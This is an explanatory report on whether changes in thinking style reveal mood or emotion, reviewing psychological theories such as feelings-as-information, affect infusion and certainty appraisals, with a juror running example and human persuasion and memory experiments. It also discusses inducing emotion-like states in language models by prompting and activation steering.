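# Changes in thinking style as evidence of emotion in people and language models

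## What thinking style means and why it might reveal emotion

Psychologists study how feelings alter memory, judgement and reasoning. Much of their work concerns what comes to mind. People in a good mood tend to recall pleasant events and judge others kindly, and people in a bad mood tend to do the reverse. Psychologists have also studied how people think, such as how closely they examine an argument or how soon they settle for a rule of thumb. Researchers have recently begun to run related experiments on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. If a sad story changes how a model reasons about something unrelated, the model may have entered an internal condition that works like a mood, or the sad words may have changed its reasoning without producing such a condition.

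### Moods, emotions and their causes

Affect is the general word for moods and emotions. In *Affect and Thought*, Forgas describes moods as weak, diffuse and lasting states with no obvious cause and little thought attached. Emotions such as fear, anger and disgust are stronger, shorter and conscious. A cyclist who has just been cut off by a car is angry at the driver, but by lunchtime may simply be irritable. Forgas adds that moods have fairly uniform effects on thinking, while the effects of specific emotions depend more on the situation.

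Two dimensions describe most of these states. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant the state is, and arousal is how calm or activated the person is. Grief and rage are both unpleasant, but rage usually comes with much higher arousal. *Core affect and the psychological construction of emotion* (2003) treats basic feelings of valence and arousal as central to both moods and emotions. Such a feeling is a mood when the person doesn't attribute it to a cause, and it begins an emotional episode when they do.

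People often get the cause of an emotion wrong, or never look for it, and experimenters make use of this. An incidental emotion has a cause unrelated to the task at hand, while an integral emotion comes from the task itself. In a trial, according to Emotion Researcher's *Emotion in the Behavior and Decision Making of Jurors and Judges*, gruesome testimony about a victim's injuries arouses integral emotion, while anger at a rude fellow juror is incidental. Incidental emotion makes for cleaner experiments because its cause gives people no information relevant to the task. Gruesome testimony is also evidence, so a juror who thinks differently after hearing it may simply be responding to what the witness said.

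### One juror, two effects

Suppose a juror arrives at a burglary trial sad because her dog is ill. The defendant fidgets. The main prosecution witness says he was outside the house at nine o'clock, but when questioned an hour later, the witness says he was there at half past ten.

Her mood might change what she thinks. She takes the fidgeting for guilt, and remembers the unflattering things she has heard about the man but forgets the kind ones. Her thoughts have become mood-congruent, meaning more negative in a bad mood and more positive in a good one. Or her mood might change how she thinks, so that she rereads her notes, compares the two times and sees that they conflict. Eich, Geraerts and colleagues (2008), in *Memory in and about Affect*, call these the substance (or content) and the style of cognition.

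Both effects can occur in one juror at once. Here, darker thoughts about the defendant make her more likely to convict, while a closer look at the witness makes her more likely to acquit. An observer therefore can't tell from her verdict alone which effect was at work, and if the two cancel out, her mood will seem to have had no effect. To detect a change in thinking style, the observer has to measure her thinking, for instance by counting the contradictions she noticed.

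Semmler and Brewer (2002), in *Effects of mood and emotion on juror processing and judgments*, measured something close to this. In a simulated trial, sad or neutral-mood jurors heard either consistent or inconsistent testimony. The sad jurors reported the inconsistencies more accurately. The consistent version was a useful check, because jurors whom sadness had merely made more fault-finding would tend to find faults there too. A weakness for the present purpose is that the sadness was integral to the case, since it came from emotional testimony for the prosecution, as Feigenson and Park (2006) point out in *Emotions and Attributions of Legal Responsibility and Blame*. They also note that mood did not affect the verdicts.

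Content effects show up in mock juries too. In *Jurymen Seldom Rule Against a Person That They Like* (Phalen, Bettis and colleagues, 2025), 2,041 participants judged civil cases. Those who reported more negative emotion towards the defendant agreed more with the plaintiff's evidence and less with the defence's, even where the evidence had nothing to do with the defendant's conduct. They also found the defendant liable more often and awarded more in damages. This is a correlation, and the emotion was again integral because the participants disliked the person they were judging. *Jurors' Emotions and Judgments of Legal Responsibility and Blame* (2016), a research review, describes the effects in such studies as modest to moderate.

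Processing style is how deeply a person analyses, how widely they search and how much they rely on rules of thumb when doing a task. Heuristic processing means judging by shortcuts, stereotypes, scripts or general impressions, as when a juror thinks a defendant is guilty because he looks like a burglar. Analytic processing, also called systematic processing, means working through the particular evidence. Exploration means trying options whose value is uncertain instead of repeating the best one known, for example by ordering an unfamiliar dish at a restaurant.

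According to Eich and colleagues, earlier research linked good moods with more superficial processing and bad moods with more analytic and vigilant processing, and later studies found that happy people are also often more creative and flexible. But whether a mood is pleasant or unpleasant is only a rough guide to thinking style. Anger is as unpleasant as sadness, yet Feigenson and Park report that it may make jurors more likely to rely on stereotypes, which is why the juror in the example is sad and not furious. There are several competing theories of why style changes, and they differ from the best-known explanation of changes in content.

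### Why associations change content

The psychologist Gordon Bower proposed that explanation, the associative network, in 1981. He treated an emotion as a unit, or node, in memory, linked to the events that occurred with it. When the node becomes active, it makes those events easier to retrieve and primes emotional themes, which then appear in free association, in fantasies and in the way people classify what they perceive. In his experiments, sad readers paid more attention to sad material, identified with the sad character in a story and later recalled more about that character.

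The news about the dog activates the sadness node in the juror's network, and activation spreads from there to linked memories and ideas, such as old losses, disappointments, and the unpleasant things people do. In *Toward better specification of the mood-congruency effect in memory*, Mayer and Gayle describe a further step in which these concepts activate others of similar valence, so that material matching the mood has more associations to connect with and is easier to learn. When the juror then has to decide what the fidgeting means, a gloomy interpretation comes to mind most easily.

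A good deal of evidence supports this pattern. Forgas recounts that happy and sad people remembered more childhood events that matched their mood, and that people who had to complete a word beginning with "can" leaned towards "candy" when happy and "cancer" when sad. But Eich and colleagues list conditions under which researchers have struggled to find the effect, including weak moods and tasks that do not let people relate the material to themselves. A rival explanation for mood-congruent judgements is that people mistake a mood they already had for a reaction to whatever they are judging.

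A small calculation makes the network's prediction concrete. It is a simplification for illustration and not Bower's own model. Let $b_j$ be the ordinary accessibility of memory $j$, $w_j$ the strength of its link to the sadness node, and $a$ the activation of that node. The chance that memory $j$ is the next to come to mind is then

$$P_j = \frac{b_j + a\,w_j}{\sum_k (b_k + a\,w_k)}$$

Suppose the juror has heard that the defendant once shouted at a neighbour and once drove a stranger to hospital. Both memories have an ordinary accessibility of 1. The memory of the shouting has a link to sadness of strength 1, and the memory of the drive has none. In a neutral mood, $a$ is 0 and each memory has an even chance of coming to mind. When $a$ rises to 1, the chance for the shouting rises to 2 in 3. Her view of the defendant becomes more negative, although she has learned nothing new about him.

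The formula leaves out matters of style, such as how many memories the juror consults before deciding, whether she compares the witness's two statements, and when she decides she has thought enough. Spreading activation changes which items come to mind but not what she does with them, so by itself it predicts a change in content but not in style. For example, it predicts that sadness will make a hasty juror's conclusion harsher without making her any less hasty.

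The qualifier "by itself" matters because a theorist could add a node for carefulness and link it to sadness. The network would then predict that sad people are also careful, but the link would be an extra assumption, and someone would have to explain where it came from.

*Spreading activation in emotional memory networks* describes the links between related nodes in such a network as bidirectional, so activation can move either way along them. The word "funeral" can therefore activate the idea of sadness in a cheerful reader, and that idea can activate its associations. Content priming is a change in behaviour caused by activated concepts and their associations, with no affective state needed.

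### Inducing emotion in a language model

A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. A user or developer gives it a text called the prompt, which the model splits into words and pieces of words and processes through a series of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers for each piece, called the hidden state, which later layers build on. These internal numbers are the model's activations. Many recent models also write out their working before they answer, and this text is called the reasoning trace. Researchers can use the trace to study style because it shows which alternatives the model considered and whether it went back to check a step. The trace is an imperfect record, though, because the written steps may not match the computation that produced the answer.

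Researchers have two main ways to bring emotion into a language model. One is emotional prompting, which puts the emotion in the prompt through a story, a role to play or a statement such as "You are happy today", the example in *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* (2026). *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) found that fixed emotional openings usually changed a model's average accuracy only a little, with effects that varied by task, model and emotion. But accuracy is a poor measure of thinking style, because a model that checks its work twice may well give the answer it would have given anyway.

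Activation steering leaves the prompt alone and changes the activations while the model runs. *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* (2026) describes it as intervening on internal representations to induce a behaviour without full retraining. To find a direction for sadness, researchers commonly record a model's hidden states on sad texts and on neutral ones, average each set, and subtract the neutral average from the sad one. The difference is a list of numbers $v$ of the same length as the hidden state. The basic steering step adds a scaled copy of it:

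$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state the model would otherwise have had, $h'$ is the one it continues with, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. When $\alpha$ is zero, nothing changes. As $\alpha$ grows, the model's output usually expresses more of the emotion, but if $\alpha$ is too large, the text tends to become incoherent.

Prompting a model to show fear and steering its activations toward fear can leave quite different reasoning traces. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a choice between a certain 5 dollars and a one-in-ten chance of 100. In the illustration, the prompted model reasoned calmly that "since the user wants me to show fear, I will avoid gambles". The steered model wrote that the sky was dark and that it was shaking, and then also declined to gamble. Tak and colleagues call the first thinking about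 emotion and the second emotional thinking. The prompted model was openly following an instruction, unlike a juror whose low mood affects her work without her noticing. The steered trace looks more like a mood, but the dark sky and the shaking are part of what the model wrote, and a frightened tone does not establish whether it weighed the bet more or less carefully.

Researchers can also test for content directly. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) builds on the finding that sad people interpret ambiguous situations more negatively. It has models complete ambiguous scenarios, and a second language model labels the emotion in what they write. A steered model that writes unhappy endings passes a test of mood-congruent content, as we would expect from activated associations in Bower's network.

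A change of style would be harder to explain that way. Suppose a model reads a story about a death in the family and then solves a puzzle with no sad answer, such as working out who sits where at a dinner table. Suppose also that, compared with after a dull story of the same length, it lists more of the possible seatings and checks each one against the rules. One explanation is that the story has put the model into an operative affective state, an internal condition that plays the causal role of an emotion across unrelated tasks. This report uses "affective state" in this functional sense throughout, which leaves open whether the model feels anything.

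The other explanation is content priming, and neither method of inducing emotion rules it out. After an emotional prompt, the story stays in the input while the model works on the puzzle. Steering removes the story, but the direction that replaces it may represent the concept of sadness and its associations. Those associations come from human writing, in which sad people often brood and go over things repeatedly. The model's extra checking might therefore come from a state that resembles a mood, or it might reproduce how people write about sad people.

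## How theories of mood explain changes in thinking style

Bower's network explains why the sad juror remembers unflattering things about the defendant, but not why she might reread her notes. Psychologists have proposed many explanations for the rereading. *Affective Ingredients* (Gasper and Spencer, 2018) groups most of the theories by what they say a mood does. A mood might use up mental capacity, make people seek or avoid thoughts that would change how they feel, or give them information about the task. Theories that treat mood as information are the most widely used.

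### Feelings as information

The psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore studied how mood affects judgements in 1983 and turned to thinking style later. They proposed that when people judge something, they often ask themselves how they feel about it. A juror deciding whether to trust the defendant notices that she feels bad, takes the feeling to be about him, and trusts him less. She can do this without recalling anything unpleasant. Schwarz (2010) writes in *Feelings-as-Information Theory* that people are more sensitive to their feelings than to where the feelings come from, and usually assume that a feeling is about whatever they are attending to. They needn't do this consciously. Time pressure makes feelings affect judgements more, presumably because people have less chance to ask what caused the feeling.

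Schwarz then extended the idea to thinking style. People usually feel bad when they are threatened or fail to get something they want, and good when things are going well. A bad mood is therefore a rough sign of a problem, and a good mood a rough sign of safety. People also adjust how they think to the situation they believe they are in, so someone in a bad mood will think as if there were a problem to solve, even when the mood has nothing to do with the task.

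Schwarz (2002) argues in *Situated Cognition and the Wisdom of Feelings* that problems call for analysis because a person who wants to change a bad situation first has to examine its features, work out what is causing what, and anticipate the results of acting. Relying on routine without looking at the particulars seems unwise in a bad situation, and so does taking further risks. In a safe situation, the usual routines have worked well enough, so there is little reason to do the extra work, and trying something untested is less risky. Schwarz therefore expects happy people to use shortcuts, but also to explore new procedures, accept riskier solutions and follow unusual associations.

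The theory therefore predicts that sad people will think in more depth and happy people will explore more. The sad juror should be more likely to compare the two times the witness gave, while the happy juror should be more likely to come up with an odd idea, such as that the witness has mixed up two evenings. An experimenter who measured only the amount of thinking would miss this difference.

In 1991 Schwarz and Herbert Bless published a version of the theory under the title "Happy and mindless, but sad and smart?". It suggested that happy people were unable or unwilling to analyse, a claim Schwarz has since dropped. In the corrected theory, a good mood gives no sign that analysis is needed, but happy people are able and willing to analyse when the task or their own goals require it. If the judge tells the jurors to go through the testimony line by line, a happy juror should do so just as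 well as a sad one. Schwarz expects sad people to be harder to talk out of analysing, because ignoring a sign of trouble can be dangerous.

The theory also predicts that the juror's mood will stop affecting how she thinks once she realises that she feels bad because her dog is ill. Her mood is then no longer evidence about anything in the courtroom. In Bower's network, the sadness node and its associations would be just as active as before, so the effect should persist. Schwarz therefore treats the disappearance of the effect as evidence against theories that trace thinking style to memory. *Feelings as information*, a chapter on the same model, says that any proper test must vary how informative the feeling seems. Many findings in the field are ambiguous because the researchers didn't do this.

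What people conclude from a feeling also depends on the question they are asking. Leonard Martin and his colleagues had happy and sad people list birds. The happy people stopped sooner when the question was whether they were satisfied with the list, but the sad people stopped sooner when it was whether they were enjoying the task. Similarly, a sad juror who asks herself whether she has read enough will keep reading, while one who asks whether she wants to go on may put the notes away. So even in these theories, a bad mood doesn't always lead to more work.

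### The affect infusion model

Joseph Forgas proposed the affect infusion model in 1995 to explain why mood sometimes affects judgements strongly and sometimes not at all. He uses "infusion" to mean that emotionally loaded material enters a person's deliberations and influences the result. In his model, whether this happens depends on which of four strategies the person uses. The strategies differ in how much new information the person has to take in and how much effort they put in.

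Mood has little or no influence on direct access and motivated processing, because neither involves constructing an answer in an open-ended way. In direct access, a person retrieves an opinion she already has, as when someone asks what she thinks of a famous politician. In motivated processing, she searches only for what serves a particular aim, such as making a good impression in a job interview.

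Heuristic and substantive processing do involve construction, and mood affects them in different ways. A person using heuristic processing answers quickly with whatever shortcut is convenient, which may be her feeling, as in Schwarz and Clore's "How do I feel about it?" A person using substantive processing works hard at something new and important, such as forming an opinion of someone she will see often. She has to notice details, recall similar cases and interpret what she finds. At each step, the associations in Bower's network make material that matches her mood easier to access.

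Thinking harder can therefore make a judgement more biased. Forgas reports that mood influenced impressions of unusual people, such as a medical student who was also a hippie, more than impressions of typical ones. Schwarz predicts nearly the opposite for feelings used as information, which should count for less when people have the time and motivation to consider other evidence. If both are right, a juror who thinks carefully relies less on her mood as a shortcut, but her mood has more chances to affect what she remembers.

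The model's ability to accommodate either result is also a weakness. Kosnes, Pothos and Tapper (2010) observe in *Increased affective influence* that it predicts infusion both when people have very little time, because they use shortcuts, and when they work through something at length. In their experiment, deliberation time affected the amount of infusion, but the complexity of the situation did not. A mood effect on a judgement is therefore weak evidence for or against the model unless the experimenter can independently determine which strategy people used.

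Unlike in Schwarz's theory, thinking style in this theory mainly determines how much mood affects the content of thought. But mood also helps determine which style a person uses, along with the familiarity of the task, its personal relevance, and the person's goals and spare mental capacity. A good mood favours heuristic processing, while a bad mood favours substantive processing.

A small calculation keeps these two roles apart. It is an illustration and not Forgas's own formula. Let $J$ be the juror's estimate, out of 100, of the chance that the defendant is guilty. Part of it is an opinion she already held, $J_0$, and part is a new opinion, $C$, that she constructs from the evidence and her memories. If $q$ is the share she constructs, then

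$$J = (1-q)\,J_0 + q\,C$$

In pure direct access $q$ is 0, and her mood has no effect. Otherwise, the difference that sadness makes is

$$J_{\text{sad}} - J_{\text{neutral}} = q_{\text{neutral}}\,(C_{\text{sad}} - C_{\text{neutral}}) + (q_{\text{sad}} - q_{\text{neutral}})\,(C_{\text{sad}} - J_0)$$

Suppose her old opinion was 40. In a neutral mood she would construct an opinion of 50 and give it a share of 0.4, so her estimate would be 44. In a sad mood she constructs a harsher opinion, 65, and gives it a share of 0.8, so her estimate is 60, which is 16 points higher. The harsher opinion would have added 6 points even if she had kept her usual share of 0.4. The other 10 arise because she constructed more of her answer. Someone who saw only her estimates, or only her verdict, could not work out this split.

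The model therefore yields two tests. In the first, experimenters compare happy and sad people on an easy task and on one that requires more constructive processing, and see whether the mood-congruent effect grows. Associative priming would produce that growth anyway, since people who retrieve more memories retrieve more of the primed ones. In the second, experimenters give everyone the same task and see whether the sad people do more constructive processing, for example by recording how much of the evidence they consult. Only this test can show that mood changes thinking style.

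### Overload and the protection of a good mood

In 1989, Mackie and Worth proposed that happy people take mental shortcuts because they have less mental capacity available. Their account starts from Bower's network, in which a good mood brings positive memories to mind. Positive memories are supposed to be more tightly connected than negative ones, so many of them arrive together and take up the capacity needed for detailed analysis. The happy juror then judges by appearances because she has too little capacity left to analyze the case in detail.

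On this account, thinking style changes because activation spreads through memory and capacity is limited. This bears on whether a change in style reveals an affective state, because if memory worked this way, activated concepts could make a person's thinking shallower with no further contribution from the mood.

The evidence has gone against the theory that good moods use up mental capacity by bringing many connected memories to mind. Schwarz objects that people analyse and brood over bad events more than good ones, which ought to make negative memories the better connected. Ellis and Ashbrook had argued in 1988 that sadness is the mood that uses up capacity. Neither version explains why a mood stops affecting thinking style when people attribute it to something irrelevant, since the memories would still be using capacity. Gasper and Spencer report that good moods may not reduce capacity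 at all and could even increase it. Alice Isen also started from the premise that positive memories are well connected, but she thought that having many connected ideas in mind at once would make happy people more creative by helping them link things that nobody had linked before.

According to the hedonic contingency hypothesis of Wegener, Petty and Smith (1995), happy people consider how a task will affect their mood before taking it on, because they have a good mood to lose. They avoid thinking hard about something depressing but examine something pleasant with care. Sad people already feel bad, so the emotional consequences matter less when they choose what to think about. On this view, a happy juror skims the photographs of the ransacked bedroom and listens closely to an entertaining witness, while a sad juror attends to both.

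This offers another explanation for one of the main findings about mood, that happy people examine persuasive messages less closely than sad people do. In many of the studies that Schwarz cites, the message argued against what people believed, and they may find such messages unpleasant to think about. To decide between the two theories, an experimenter has to vary how pleasant the material is. Happy people should use shortcuts with both cheerful and gloomy material if they are relying on a sign of safety, but only with gloomy material if they are protecting their mood. Gasper and Spencer cite several studies in which happy people examined agreeable messages more closely, so at least part of the effect seems to depend on how pleasant people expect the thinking to be.

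Happy people don't always protect their mood, though. According to Raghunathan and Trope's mood-as-resource model, a good mood can make bad news about oneself easier to bear, so happy people are more willing to consider it. Gasper and Spencer reconcile this with hedonic contingency by proposing that the response depends on whether the person needs the information. For example, a happy patient may read a worrying leaflet about her own illness but throw away one about somebody else's.

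The two theories might also disagree about risk. Schwarz expects happy people to accept riskier solutions because the situation seems safe. If happy people are mainly guarding their mood, they might turn down a bet because losing would upset them. The hedonic contingency hypothesis is about how closely people examine messages, so this second prediction extends it to gambling.

### Relying on what one already knows

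Bless kept the idea that moods signal safety or trouble, but he argued that a good mood leads people to trust their general knowledge, including scripts for how familiar events unfold and stereotypes of the people in them. In his view, sadness signals that something is wrong, so sad people trust this knowledge less and pay attention to the details of the situation. *Mood and the Regulation of Mental Abstraction* describes this as mood regulating how abstractly people think.

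This theory makes different predictions from the theory that happy people think less, though the two sound similar. A happy juror who relies on her script for burglaries may falsely remember testimony that the defendant was carrying a bag, because her script includes one. She should also notice anything that clashes with the script, such as a burglar stopping to feed the cat. And because following a script is easy, she should have more attention left for other things, whereas Mackie and Worth would expect her to have less.

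Fiedler describes the difference as one between assimilation, which means fitting new information into what one already knows, and accommodation, which means changing what one knows to fit the information. If the burglar turns out to be a retired headmaster, the happy juror decides that he must have fallen on hard times, which fits what the juror already believes about burglars, while the sad juror revises her idea of who commits burglaries. Fiedler also calls these loose and tight thinking. His account may explain why happy people seem both more prone to stereotypes and more creative, since both involve going beyond the facts in front of them.

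These theories don't imply that happy people are worse thinkers. Gasper and Spencer point out that shortcuts usually work well, and that being willing to judge from small samples can make decisions quicker and more often correct. Different moods help with different tasks, which is another reason not to measure thinking style by accuracy.

### Why anger and fear should differ

Most of the accounts so far divide moods into good and bad, so they do little to distinguish anger from fear. Appraisal theories do distinguish them. An appraisal is a person's evaluation, often automatic, of what an event means for her goals, including who caused it and how certain the outcome is. In Schwarz's example, anger and sadness can both follow a loss, but people get angry when they hold somebody responsible for it and sad when they don't, so an emotion carries more specific information than a mood.

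People are less likely to mistake an emotion than a mood for a reaction to something else, because an emotion is about something specific. Schwarz says that when people name their feelings with specific emotion words, this alone can remove the feelings' effect on unrelated judgements. Researchers may therefore remove the effect they want to study if they check that an induction has worked by asking people exactly which emotion they feel.

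In 2000 Lerner and Keltner argued that researchers should predict an emotion's influence from its appraisals and not just its valence. Anger and fear are both unpleasant, but fear comes with uncertainty about what will happen, while an angry person tends to feel sure of what happened and who did it. Their approach predicts that fearful people will see more risk and angry people less. Lerner and her colleagues found this pattern in a national survey soon after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

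Tiedens and Linton applied the idea to thinking style in 2001. People who feel certain should rely more on shortcuts and stereotypes because they have less reason to look further, while people who feel uncertain should examine the evidence. Gasper and Spencer list anger, disgust and contentment among the emotions that involve certainty, and worry, surprise and fear among those that involve uncertainty. So an angry juror should think more like a contented juror than a frightened one. The theory also offers another explanation for why happy people use shortcuts, since happiness often comes with a feeling of certainty.

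According to the certainty account, sadness can lead to either careful analysis or reliance on first impressions. If the juror is waiting for the vet to call with test results, she is sad and uncertain, so she should look closely at the evidence. If her dog died last week, she is sad but certain, so she should rely more on her first impressions. A theory based only on valence would predict analysis in both cases. Under the certainty account, an experiment that induces sadness with a story about a death might get the opposite result from one that uses a story about a missing child.

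Properties other than certainty may also explain changes in thinking style. Gable and Harmon-Jones propose that style depends on how strongly a state drives a person towards a goal. On their account, a strong drive such as desire or fear narrows attention to details, and a weak one widens it, whether the state is pleasant or not. Other researchers think arousal is responsible. Gasper and Spencer criticise experiments for rarely separating these properties. Fear is unpleasant, uncertain and urgent, and it makes people want to get away, so showing that fear changes style does not show which of these features is responsible.

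### Mood as feedback on the current style

In *The affective control of thought* (2014), Huntsinger, Isbell and Clore proposed a more radical theory, the affect-as-cognitive-feedback account, in which no mood has its own thinking style. Instead, mood affects whether people keep using whichever way of thinking is dominant at the time, because of habit, the task or something they have just been doing. A good mood acts as a go signal, so they continue thinking that way, and a bad mood acts as a stop signal, so they don't.

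This account grew out of the theory of feelings as information. Clore and Huntsinger (2007), in *How emotions inform judgment and regulate thought*, had described good feelings as validating whatever thoughts are accessible and bad feelings as invalidating them. Clore, Schiller and Shaked explain that a feeling can affect thinking style because people take it to be about whatever is accessible in their minds, which during problem solving may be their approach to the problem. The juror can then take her sadness as a sign that her approach isn't working, rather than as a reaction to the defendant. As in Schwarz's theory, the influence should disappear if she attributes the feeling to something else.

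People usually rely on shortcuts and general impressions by default, so the account predicts the usual finding that happy people keep using them, while sad people give them up and look at the details. But suppose the juror is an accountant who has spent the week checking invoices, and close checking has become her dominant style. Sadness should then make her less thorough, and happiness should make her more so. Isbell, Lair and Rovenpor (2016), in *The impact of affect on out-group judgments*, report a reversal of this kind after they made a detailed style more accessible. If no style is dominant, the account predicts that mood will make no difference.

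A little arithmetic shows what this does to the link between valence and style. Suppose shortcuts are the dominant style in a proportion $p$ of situations, and analysis is dominant in the rest. Count a shift towards analysis as $+1$ and a shift away from it as $-1$. Sadness stops whichever style is dominant, so its average effect is

$$p \times (+1) + (1-p) \times (-1) = 2p - 1$$

The average depends entirely on which habits people bring to the task. If shortcuts are dominant nine times out of ten, the average is 0.8, and sad people look clearly analytic. If the two styles are equally common, the average is 0. If analysis is dominant eight times out of ten, the average is −0.6, and sad people look careless. Decades of experiments could therefore find that sadness goes with analysis simply because the participants usually started out with shortcuts.

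*Affect-as-information about processing styles* calls the supposedly direct relationship between mood and style "highly tenuous". If that is right, an observer can't infer that a person is in a bad mood because she has become more careful. She might be sad and have abandoned her shortcuts, or happy and have stuck with a careful habit. The observer would need to know how she was inclined to think before the mood began.

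Researchers can test Schwarz's theory against the feedback account by making analysis the dominant style. Schwarz expects happy people to analyse when a task calls for it, so they should analyse as much as sad people do. The feedback account predicts that happy people will analyse more than sad people, because sad people will drop the careful style. The reversals that Isbell and her colleagues have found are therefore a bigger problem for Schwarz's theory than the disappearance of the mood effect would be.

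Bless and Burger defend the general-knowledge account by arguing that knowing how to carry out a task is also a kind of prior knowledge. On their view, when an experimenter gets people to focus on details, the happy ones rely on that procedure just as they would on a script. Gasper and Spencer find it unclear which description is right. Bless and Burger's reply preserves the claim that happy people trust what they know. But if "what they know" includes any procedure they have recently used, the theory no longer predicts that happy people will use shortcuts, so on this account too, valence has no fixed link to thinking style.

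### What each theory predicts

The table shows the predictions for someone whose feeling is unrelated to the task. Most of these theories deal with good and bad moods in general. "No separate prediction" means that the theory itself gives no reason to distinguish anger or fear from other bad feelings.

| Theory | Happy | Sad | Angry | Fearful | What should remove or reverse the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
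| Feelings as information | Shortcuts; novel and riskier solutions | Close analysis; caution | Depends on the appraisal: someone is to blame | Depends on the appraisal: there is danger | Attributing the feeling to an irrelevant cause; for happy people, a task that demands analysis |
| Affect infusion | More heuristic processing; kinder judgements if the answer is constructed | More substantive processing; harsher judgements if the answer is constructed | No separate prediction | No separate prediction | A stored answer or a strong specific goal removes the effect on content |
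| Reduced capacity (Mackie and Worth) | Shortcuts, for lack of room to analyse | More analysis than happy people | No separate prediction | No separate prediction | A task light enough to leave capacity free |
| Hedonic contingency | Close attention to pleasant material, little to depressing material | Attention depends less on how the material feels | No separate prediction | No separate prediction | Changing how pleasant the material is |
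| General knowledge | Scripts and stereotypes, with attention to spare | Attention to particulars | No separate prediction | No separate prediction | A reason to distrust the script |
| Assimilation and accommodation | Fits new facts to old ideas | Revises old ideas to fit new facts | No separate prediction | No separate prediction | A task that requires the other way of thinking |
| Certainty appraisals | Shortcuts if the happiness brings certainty | Analysis if uncertain, shortcuts if certain | Shortcuts and stereotypes; lower estimates of risk | Analysis; higher estimates of risk | Changing how certain the person feels |
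| Feedback on the dominant style | Keeps the dominant style | Drops the dominant style | No separate prediction | No separate prediction | Making a different style dominant reverses it |

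## What experiments on people have found

To test these theories, experimenters usually put people in a mood and then give them a second task, which they describe as part of a separate study. *Can Sadness Be Good for You?* (Forgas, 2014) lists several ways to create the mood, including films, music, happy or sad memories, and good or bad feedback on a test. It is hard to find a second task that distinguishes a change in how people think from a change in how gloomy their thoughts are.

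### Strong and weak arguments

The best-known way to measure how closely people read a persuasive message is to compare their responses to strong and weak arguments. Schwarz, Bless and Bohner (1991) explain that when people read a message carefully, their own thoughts about it determine how far they change their minds, so strong arguments persuade them more than weak or flawed ones. People who only skim respond to both in much the same way.

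Bless, Bohner and colleagues used this measure in two experiments with 162 female university students (*Mood and persuasion*, 1990). The students recalled happy or sad experiences and then received a message arguing for higher student fees, a position they disagreed with. The sad students changed their minds only if the arguments were strong. Strong and weak arguments persuaded the happy students equally, unless the experimenters had told them to pay attention to the content. So happy students could tell good arguments from bad ones when they had a reason to, as Schwarz's corrected theory predicts.

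In the second experiment, some students did a distracting task during the message. The distraction removed the advantage of strong arguments among the sad students but made no difference to the happy ones, presumably because they were doing little close reading anyway.

The quantity of interest is a difference between two differences. If $S$ is the average response to strong arguments and $W$ the average response to weak ones, then

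$$D = (S_{\text{sad}} - W_{\text{sad}}) - (S_{\text{happy}} - W_{\text{happy}})$$

Hughes (2006), in *Negative Affect as a Danger Signal*, reprints the average fees, in Deutschmarks, that students in the first experiment recommended. Sad students recommended 59.29 after strong arguments and 45.63 after weak ones, a gap of 13.66. Happy students recommended 53.98 and 47.78, a gap of 6.20, so $D$ is 7.46. Students who had neither a mood induction nor a message recommended 48.44. Hughes's table does not show which instructions the students had. If it combines students who had different instructions, that could be why there is a gap for happy students.

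If sadness had simply made the students more hostile to higher fees, both of their averages would have fallen, and the gap between them could have stayed the same. $D$ is therefore better evidence of a change in style than an average opinion is, but it is harder to estimate. If experimenters divide the same people equally into four groups, the standard error of $D$ is twice that of the overall difference between happy and sad people, so they need about four times as many participants to estimate $D$ as precisely. Bless and colleagues spread 162 students over two experiments and several conditions, so their estimate must have been rough.

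Large replications have tested the measure without involving mood. In the Many Labs 3 project, 2,365 participants found strong arguments more compelling than weak ones, but the gap was not reliably larger among people who enjoy thinking hard, according to FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, an entry in an online atlas of replications. Using a revised procedure with 1,219 people, researchers at nine sites did find a larger gap among those who enjoy thinking hard, though *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat* describes this difference as much smaller than in the original study. Differences between groups in how much they notice argument quality are therefore small and easy to miss, and the same could be true of mood effects measured this way.

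Experiments that induced mood in other ways provide some support for the mood effect. Sinclair, Mark and Clore (1994) used the weather, and Hughes describes their study as a replication of the 1990 result. When they reminded people that weather can affect mood, strong arguments were more persuasive whatever the mood. Schwarz considers this test essential. Gasper and Spencer cite several more experiments in which happy people responded less to argument quality than people in neutral or negative moods. They also cite a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of many studies.

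Hughes's own experiment gave a different result. She had 183 people read strong or weak arguments for a compulsory statistics course after a neutral, openly negative or subliminal negative mood induction. Only the neutral group noticed the difference in quality. However, the subliminal group reported feeling no worse than the neutral group, so it is unclear whether the subliminal induction worked.

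Hughes attributes this result to her weak messages, which contained as many statistics as the strong ones and differed only in their logic. Spotting a fallacy takes more work than noticing that a message lacks statistics. People in a bad mood might therefore read more carefully than happy people but less carefully than people in a neutral mood. Hughes proposed this after seeing the results, and she had no happy group to check it against. Her experiment doesn't contradict the difference between happy and sad people that Bless and colleagues found, but it counts against the stronger claim that sadness makes people more analytic than usual.

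In *Affect and persuasion*, a good mood made people less inclined to process either the content of a message or the cues around it. A happy person who skims the arguments may therefore ignore the speaker's credentials too, instead of relying on them.

Gasper and Spencer describe research in which mood changed how people processed a message only when they were moderately motivated and able to think about it. When motivation and ability were both very low or both very high, mood instead changed how much people liked the message. Other studies haven't found this pattern. If the pattern is real, an experimenter who chooses a very easy or very important topic could find that people's opinions match their moods but miss mood's effect on thinking style.

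### Details, shortcuts and mental effort

If sad people pay more attention to particulars, they should also remember them better. Forgas describes a field experiment in which he and his colleagues put toy cars and other trinkets near the checkout of a small suburban shop. They compared cold, rainy days, when sad music played in the shop, with bright days, when cheerful music played. An assistant outside asked departing customers what they had seen. Customers on the gloomy days remembered the objects significantly better. But customers chose when to shop, and people who go out in the rain may differ in other ways from those who shop on bright days.

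A laboratory experiment by the same group avoids this problem, because the experimenters decided who became sad. People looked at photographs of a car crash or a wedding. An hour later they recalled happy or sad events from their lives, then answered questions about the photographs. Some of the questions contained false details, such as a stop sign where the photograph showed a yield sign. In a memory test 45 minutes later, the happy people had absorbed more of the false details and the sad people almost none. The sad people were also better at telling true details from false ones, so they hadn't simply become more inclined to say no. A stop sign has no obvious emotional meaning, so it is hard to explain this result as sad thoughts bringing other sad thoughts to mind.

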